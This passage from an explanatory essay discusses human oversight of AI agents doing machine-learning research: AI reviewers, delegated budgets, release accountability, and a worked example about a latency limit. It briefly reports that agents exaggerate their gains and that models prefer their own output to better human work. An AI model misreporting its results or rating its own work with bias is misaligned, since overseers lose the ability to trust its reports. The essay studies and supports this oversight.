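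AI reviewers are most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a run exists for every number in a report. They can also look for flaws in a plan, as they did at Salesforce. In both uses, a person can check what the reviewer found. It is much riskier to let a reviewer's approval settle whether the objective was right, because nobody would learn what the reviewer had missed.

### What better models may change

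Some reasons for keeping a person involved are weaknesses in today's models. Agents settle on an idea too early, lose rules when their context is compacted, misjudge which result matters and exaggerate their gains. Better models and harnesses may fix all of these, and a team should drop a check when tests show that it no longer catches anything. Requiring a person to approve every command is already a good candidate for removal.

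The amount of work that models direct is growing quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which could be biased. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. But if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a rise that large is hard to explain by bias alone.

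Claude can lead a piece of work without having the authority to approve it, just as a senior engineer may lead a project whose budget someone else controls. The 26% figure therefore doesn't measure how many decisions about spending or release the company has handed over. Chan and colleagues suggest two measures that would help: surveys of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

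Other reasons for a person to decide don't depend on how capable the model is. One is that some choices trade one group's interests against another's. Meta's final ranker led people to search more but made suggestions slower to appear. A better model could predict both effects more accurately, but a person would still have to decide how much delay a given increase in searches is worth. Setting the weight on downstream engagement to 0.7 was the same kind of choice.

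Spending and releases also need approval from someone with the authority to give it. A company can delegate part of that authority to an agent, as Meta does when an engineer approves a compute budget and the agent decides how to use it. As agents prove reliable, the budget can grow and the engineer can check less often, but a person still decides how large the budget is and whether to withdraw it.

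Finally, if a released model harms someone, a person or an organisation must be able to explain the decision to release it, compensate the victim and face consequences. *MLE Agents* calls for explicit human accountability for what agents produce. Law and custom could change how responsibility is divided, but an agent can't pay damages or lose a job.

A signature alone doesn't provide this accountability, because someone who approves a model without understanding the evidence can't prevent the harm they would be blamed for. That understanding may become harder to maintain. Meta's engineers expect to shift from running experiments to directing research, which they say demands deeper expertise, but Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One remedy is for engineers to run an occasional experiment themselves,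 even when an agent could do it faster.

Suppose the repeat runs at the company with the product manuals confirm that the new recipe answers 73% of questions correctly, up from 70%, but that its answers now take 2.4 seconds on average, which is over the two-second limit. The agent can measure the delay, look for a faster version and estimate how many customers will give up waiting. But it should leave any decision to relax the limit to the manager responsible for customer service, who can decide after seeing the accuracy and the response time and trying a few of the slower answers.
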